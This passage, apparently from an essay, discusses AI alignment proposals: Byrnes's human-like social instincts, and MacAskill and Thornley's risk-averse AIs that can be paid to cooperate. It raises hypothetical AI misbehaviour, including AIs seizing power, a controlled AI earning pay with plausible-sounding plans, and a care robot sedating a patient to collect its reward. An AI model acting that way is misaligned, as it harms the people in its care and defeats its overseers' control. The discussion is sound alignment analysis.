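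Byrnes would fix the agent's setting permanently at "friend". A reader of the *Notes* doubts that engineers can copy only the kind part of human nature. The reader suspects that the processes that produce friendship also tend to produce enmity, and that a more capable system would increasingly resist attempts to separate the two. Neither has evidence on this yet.

The most different alternative, favoured by another commenter on the *Notes*, drops compassion altogether. William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose making AIs averse to risk. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power, so people could pay it to cooperate whatever else it wanted. Byrnes objects that an AI free to act on its own could simply take what it wanted, and that one under close control would earn its payment by offering plans that sounded good. The commenter conceded that Byrnes had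 "genuinely found a flaw", but still thinks the proposal works if people can trust the AI enough to let it act. A simpler limitation is that, for a care robot paid for quiet nights, sedating a patient may be the safest way to earn the payment, so an aversion to risk would give the robot no reason to refit her splint.

Byrnes writes of his own preferred plan, a truth-seeking AI with something like human social instincts, "I hate it and expect it to fail", though he thinks the alternatives are worse. He is imagining a world in which several groups are about to build AIs powerful enough to take over, and there is little time to correct mistakes. The engineers of a care robot, by contrast, could test it on cases where the cue occurs without the harm or the harm without the cue, and switch it off if it responded to the cue rather than the harm.
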